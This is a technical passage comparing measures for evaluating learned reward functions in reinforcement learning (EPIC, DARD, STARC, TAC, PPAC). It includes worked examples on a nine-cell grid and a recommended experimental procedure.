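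In one test, the agent had to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls. Agents trained on a reward model fitted to a shaped version of the true reward did at least as well as those trained on the true reward. EPIC nevertheless measured a distance of 0.69 between this model and the true reward, while DARD measured 0.03. On Reacher, a simulated robot arm, agents trained on a preference-learned reward had a return of 33, compared with 82 for the reward fitted to values. Under EPIC, the preference-learned reward was slightly closer to the true reward (0.165 compared with 0.182). Under DARD, it was further away (0.064 compared with 0.050), but this gap looks small next to the difference in returns.

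A constant added to every reward cancels in DARD for the same reason as in EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a regret bound for DARD. They also warn that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when all nearby moves have almost the same reward, which is true of large parts of many grids.

### STARC: compare what policies can act on

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of measures called Standardised Reward Comparison metrics. Each measure has three steps, and the simplest way to carry out the first is

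c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′)]

Here V^π is the value of each state under a fixed policy π, such as moving at random, and S′ is the state that move a leads to. The result is the move's advantage over following π from the current state. It resembles the optimal advantage, but uses π as the baseline instead of the best policy.

The second step removes the scale by dividing these advantages by their overall size, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares. The third step computes an ordinary distance between the two resulting lists of numbers.

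STARC averages reward over the next state S′, so it ignores a kind of difference that EPIC counts. For example, suppose a van enters a tunnel and comes out of one of two exits at random. Moving some reward from one exit to the other leaves the average unchanged, so no policy's expected reward changes.

The guarantee covers every pair of policies, not just the best ones. Let J be a policy's true expected return and d the STARC distance. If the learned reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

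J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

where U depends on the board but not on the rewards. There is also a lower bound. For some pair of policies that the learned reward puts in this order, the loss is at least L · (max J − min J) · d, for another positive constant L. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

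EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on the size of the rewards, which can be huge even on a board where all policies earn nearly the same. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should instead be compared with the difference between what the best and worst policies earn.

In a test of 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random decision processes with 32 states, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same kind of normalisation and distance as the other two. Using sums of absolute values instead of squares raised STARC's correlation to 0.873.

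Estimating the distance from samples can break these properties. On Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy, although the exact distance is 0 and the maximum is 2. They suspect that noise inflated the estimate because it sums absolute values. A small grid avoids this problem because a computer can calculate the distance exactly.

### Measures that don't need the true reward

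With people as labellers, there is no true reward to compare with. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, therefore compare a reward with a set of preferences. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, is a rank correlation known as Kendall's tau-b:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, it equals twice the label accuracy minus 1, so a model with 90% accuracy scores 0.8. Its main advantages over label accuracy are that it handles ties sensibly and can be used with whole episodes.

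The first user study used a 4 by 4 grid where an agent must find food and water. Eleven practitioners repeatedly chose between two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient. The preferences came from the task's own score, so they were correct by construction. On this grid, coefficients computed from 12 trajectories correlated highly with those computed from 1,200.

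*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) collected only 10 preferences per round in its main experiments. A later analysis with 400 found that the coefficient predicted success reliably only above a certain number of preferences. The paper still recommends the coefficient as a low-effort check when enough preferences are available.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth version of the coefficient as a training loss. A reward model trained this way needs an independent check, using a different measure or at least new pairs of a different kind.

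#### PPAC: rank a ladder of policies

The Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC) compares rankings of policies rather than rankings of trajectories. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues start with pairs of trajectories from the same starting state. They assume that all the preferred trajectories come from an optimal expert and all the rejected ones from a single weaker policy.

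They first copy the weaker policy from the rejected trajectories. From the preferred ones, they estimate the expert's action values, Q. They then improve the weak policy in small steps, each of which makes moves with a high expert value more likely:

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp(Â(s, a) / α)

Here Â is the expert's value for move a minus its average over the current policy's moves, and α controls the size of the step. This produces a series of policies ordered from worst to best. The candidate reward scores episodes sampled from each policy, and these scores are used to rank the policies. PPAC is the Spearman rank correlation between this ranking and the original order, averaged over the starting states. With five policies, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

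Wang and colleagues prove that every step improves the policy if the expert's action values are exact. But exact values would determine the reward, since r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], and they note that demonstrations don't determine it. In practice, the ladder is therefore a reasonable guess at a ranking. It also requires an expert, so it doesn't apply to most of the data in this field, which consists of pairs of random segments.

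The grid-world test used ten versions of DoorKey, an 8 by 8 board where the agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. Each version had five expert trajectories and five from a half-trained agent.

| Candidate reward | STARC distance | TAC | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Shaped copy | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Small bonus for a second cell | 1.66 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
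| Large bonus for a second cell | 1.73 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Constant reward | 1.60 | −1.00 | −0.94 |

PPAC is the only measure in the table that puts the rewards in the intended order. The STARC figure for the shaped copy should be zero, so sampling error probably dominates that column. The comparison with TAC is uneven because TAC used trajectories from only two policies, while PPAC used trajectories from five. Wang and colleagues also assume the rewards' order of quality from how they built them. They report no policy regret for these rewards, so it is unclear whether the small bonus did enough harm to justify a score of 0.64.

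### Three learned rewards on the nine-cell board

The nine-cell board is small enough to calculate all of these measures except DARD by hand. Its rewards are as before (10 for the goal, −3 for mud, −1 otherwise), but the discount factor is now 0.9, so that endless episodes have a finite return. The three learned rewards are:

- a copy with every number doubled;
- a copy with 3 added to every move;
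- a copy with 3 added to every move that ends in a3, including a bump against the edge.

The EPIC figures weight every cell-move pair equally. The STARC figures use the advantage over random moves and half the usual distance, so they range from 0 to 1, like the EPIC figures.

| Measure | Doubled | 3 added everywhere | 3 added in a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | goes to the goal | avoids the goal forever | stays in a3 |
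| Policy regret | 0 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| Normalised return | 1 | −0.41 | −0.43 |
| EPIC, ending ignored | 0 | **0** | 0.17 |
| EPIC, zero reward after the end | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| STARC, zero reward after the end | 0 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| TAC, four episodes | 1 | −0.60 | 0.18 |
| PPAC, five policies | 1 | −1 | **1** |

The two figures in bold are failures to detect a reward that ruins the agent's behaviour.

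#### The missing end of the episode

If the offset is above about 2.2, the agent does better by never finishing. Yet even with an offset of 3, EPIC gives a distance of exactly zero when applied to the reward function as it stands, because the constant cancels from the canonical form.

The repair is the one that worked for reward learning, an absorbing state with a reward of zero, applied here to both functions. The constant then applies only before the end, and it no longer cancels. These are the canonical forms, leaving out a number that all the rows of a column share:

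| Transition | True reward | 3 added before the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary move | −1 | 1.7 |
| Into the mud | −3 | −0.3 |
| Into the goal | 10 | 10 |
| After the end | 0 | 0 |

Unlike entering the goal, every move that doesn't end the episode has risen by γc = 2.7, because it leads to at least one more move that collects the constant. An ordinary move is now better than having finished, so the agent avoids the goal.

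The STARC distance also depends on whether rewards continue after the episode ends. If the constant still applied then, V^π would rise by c/(1 − γ) in every state, the advantages would stay the same, and the distance would be zero. That would be correct for an agent that keeps collecting the constant after reaching the goal. With zero reward after the end, the distance is 0.90, close to the maximum, because on this board rewarding an agent for every move is almost the opposite of rewarding it for reaching the goal.

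#### Distance and harm

The bonus in a3 reduces the intended reward the agent earns slightly more than the constant does, because an agent starting in c2 also crosses the mud on its way to a3. But the bonus has a STARC distance of only 0.24. It changes the reward of four of the 32 moves, and the loss comes from the agent repeating two of them forever.

An erroneous reward of −30 for mud leaves the best policies on this board unchanged, but it has a larger distance under both measures than the bonus that traps the agent. Its distance is 0.44 under EPIC, with zero reward after the end, and 0.30 under STARC. The larger distances are reasonable because the error changes how bad policies compare with each other and can do harm on other boards. However, neither distance is an estimate of regret on a particular board.

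The guarantees from EPIC and STARC don't help much on this board. The best policy averages 7.6 and the worst −20, so no agent can lose more than 27.6, but EPIC's bound for the bonus in a3 allows a loss of more than 1,000. STARC bounds the loss, as a fraction of the 27.6 range, by a constant U times the distance. The bonus makes the agent lose 65% of the range at a distance of 0.24, so U must be at least 2.7. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at distances above 0.37.

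#### Which episodes the label-based measures see

The TAC row uses four episodes that start at a1: the dry route to the goal through a3, the muddy route, 20 moves that go to a3 and stay there, and 20 moves back and forth between a1 and a2. Under the true reward, the dry route is best, the muddy route is second and the last two tie.

The added constant reverses four of the five untied pairs, for a score of (1 − 4)/5 = −0.60. This happens only because the episodes differ in length; if they were equally long, every pair would keep its order and the score would be 1. Muslimani and colleagues prove that an added constant does not change TAC, but only for an infinite horizon.

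The bonus in a3 reverses two pairs and breaks the tie, which gives (3 − 2)/√(5 × 6) = 0.18. Without the episode that stays in a3, the score would have been a perfect 1. The most useful episodes for TAC therefore come from an agent trained on the learned reward, because they show what that reward encourages.

#### PPAC and the constant

Wang and colleagues state that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change PPAC. That is true under the paper's definition of a policy's value, which assumes an infinite horizon. But the formula for estimating that value sums rewards over the length of each sampled trajectory, which can vary.

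To test the claim, take five policies that go from a1 to the goal in 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 moves. The slower ones first waste moves between a1 and a2, and all of them then take the dry route through a3. With c added to every move, an episode of n moves returns

10(c − 1) + (20 − 9c) · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

| Moves to the goal | 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True return | −3.7 | −2.3 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
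| Return with 3 added | 17.8 | 17.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 14.9 |

The ranking reverses, so PPAC falls from 1 to −1. This happens for any c above 20/9, the same threshold at which the agent starts to avoid the goal. The claimed invariance therefore fails when trajectories have different lengths, which is helpful here because it exposes the offset. If every trajectory had the same number of rewarded moves, the invariance would hold and PPAC would not detect the offset, but the offset would be harmless.

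The DoorKey results suggest the same effect. A constant reward had a rank correlation of −0.94 there. If the constant had made no difference, all the policies would have tied, as they do under a reward of zero, and the correlation would have been undefined. The constant was probably positive, and the weaker policies probably took longer and so collected more of it. A negative constant would then have scored close to +0.94 despite containing no information about the key, the door or the goal.

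The bonus in a3 gets a perfect PPAC score because all five policies pass through a3 once without lingering. If the slower policies wasted their moves in a3 instead, the score would be −1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score is reassuring only within the range of the trajectories provided. The policies range from weak to expert, and an agent that exploits the learned reward may fall outside that range.

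### A procedure for a grid experiment

Before calculating anything, the experimenter should decide what happens after an episode ends and write it into both reward functions. This is usually an absorbing state with zero reward. The rest of the procedure uses the measures together because each misses something.

1. **Solve the board for the learned reward and report policy regret.** Report the share of starting cells from which the agent reaches the goal as well, and don't put a floor under very low returns. This catches any error that changes the best behaviour on the board, including offsets and loops.
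2. **Solve it again on altered boards.** Move a wall, block the best route or make some moves slip, and compute the regret on each. This catches errors such as the exaggerated penalty for mud, which do no harm on the original board.
3. **Calculate EPIC twice, with the ending ignored and with zero reward after it.** A distance near zero in the first calculation and well above zero in the second points to a constant offset. If the reward model is a neural network that takes both states as inputs, add DARD, because EPIC may be measuring the model's guesses about impossible moves.
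4. **Calculate STARC exactly, from the board's transitions.** This catches errors in how the learned reward ranks poor policies, which affect an agent that is still learning or can't find the best policy.
5. **Calculate TAC on held-out pairs.** Include episodes of different lengths and episodes from the agent trained in step 1. With simulated labels, this shows how much of the gap the labels alone can reveal, which is all that will be available when people replace the program.
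6. **Add PPAC only if there are expert demonstrations.** Check that the ladder includes policies that waste time in different places, and report the length of their episodes beside the score.

Together, these results help identify the fault. High regret with a moderate distance suggests a small reward term the agent can collect repeatedly, so the experimenter should look for loops with a positive total reward. Zero regret with a large distance suggests an error that this board doesn't expose, and tests on the altered boards will show whether it matters. If regret is high but TAC is close to 1, the labelled pairs probably leave out the behaviour the agent has found, so the next labels should come from its own episodes.
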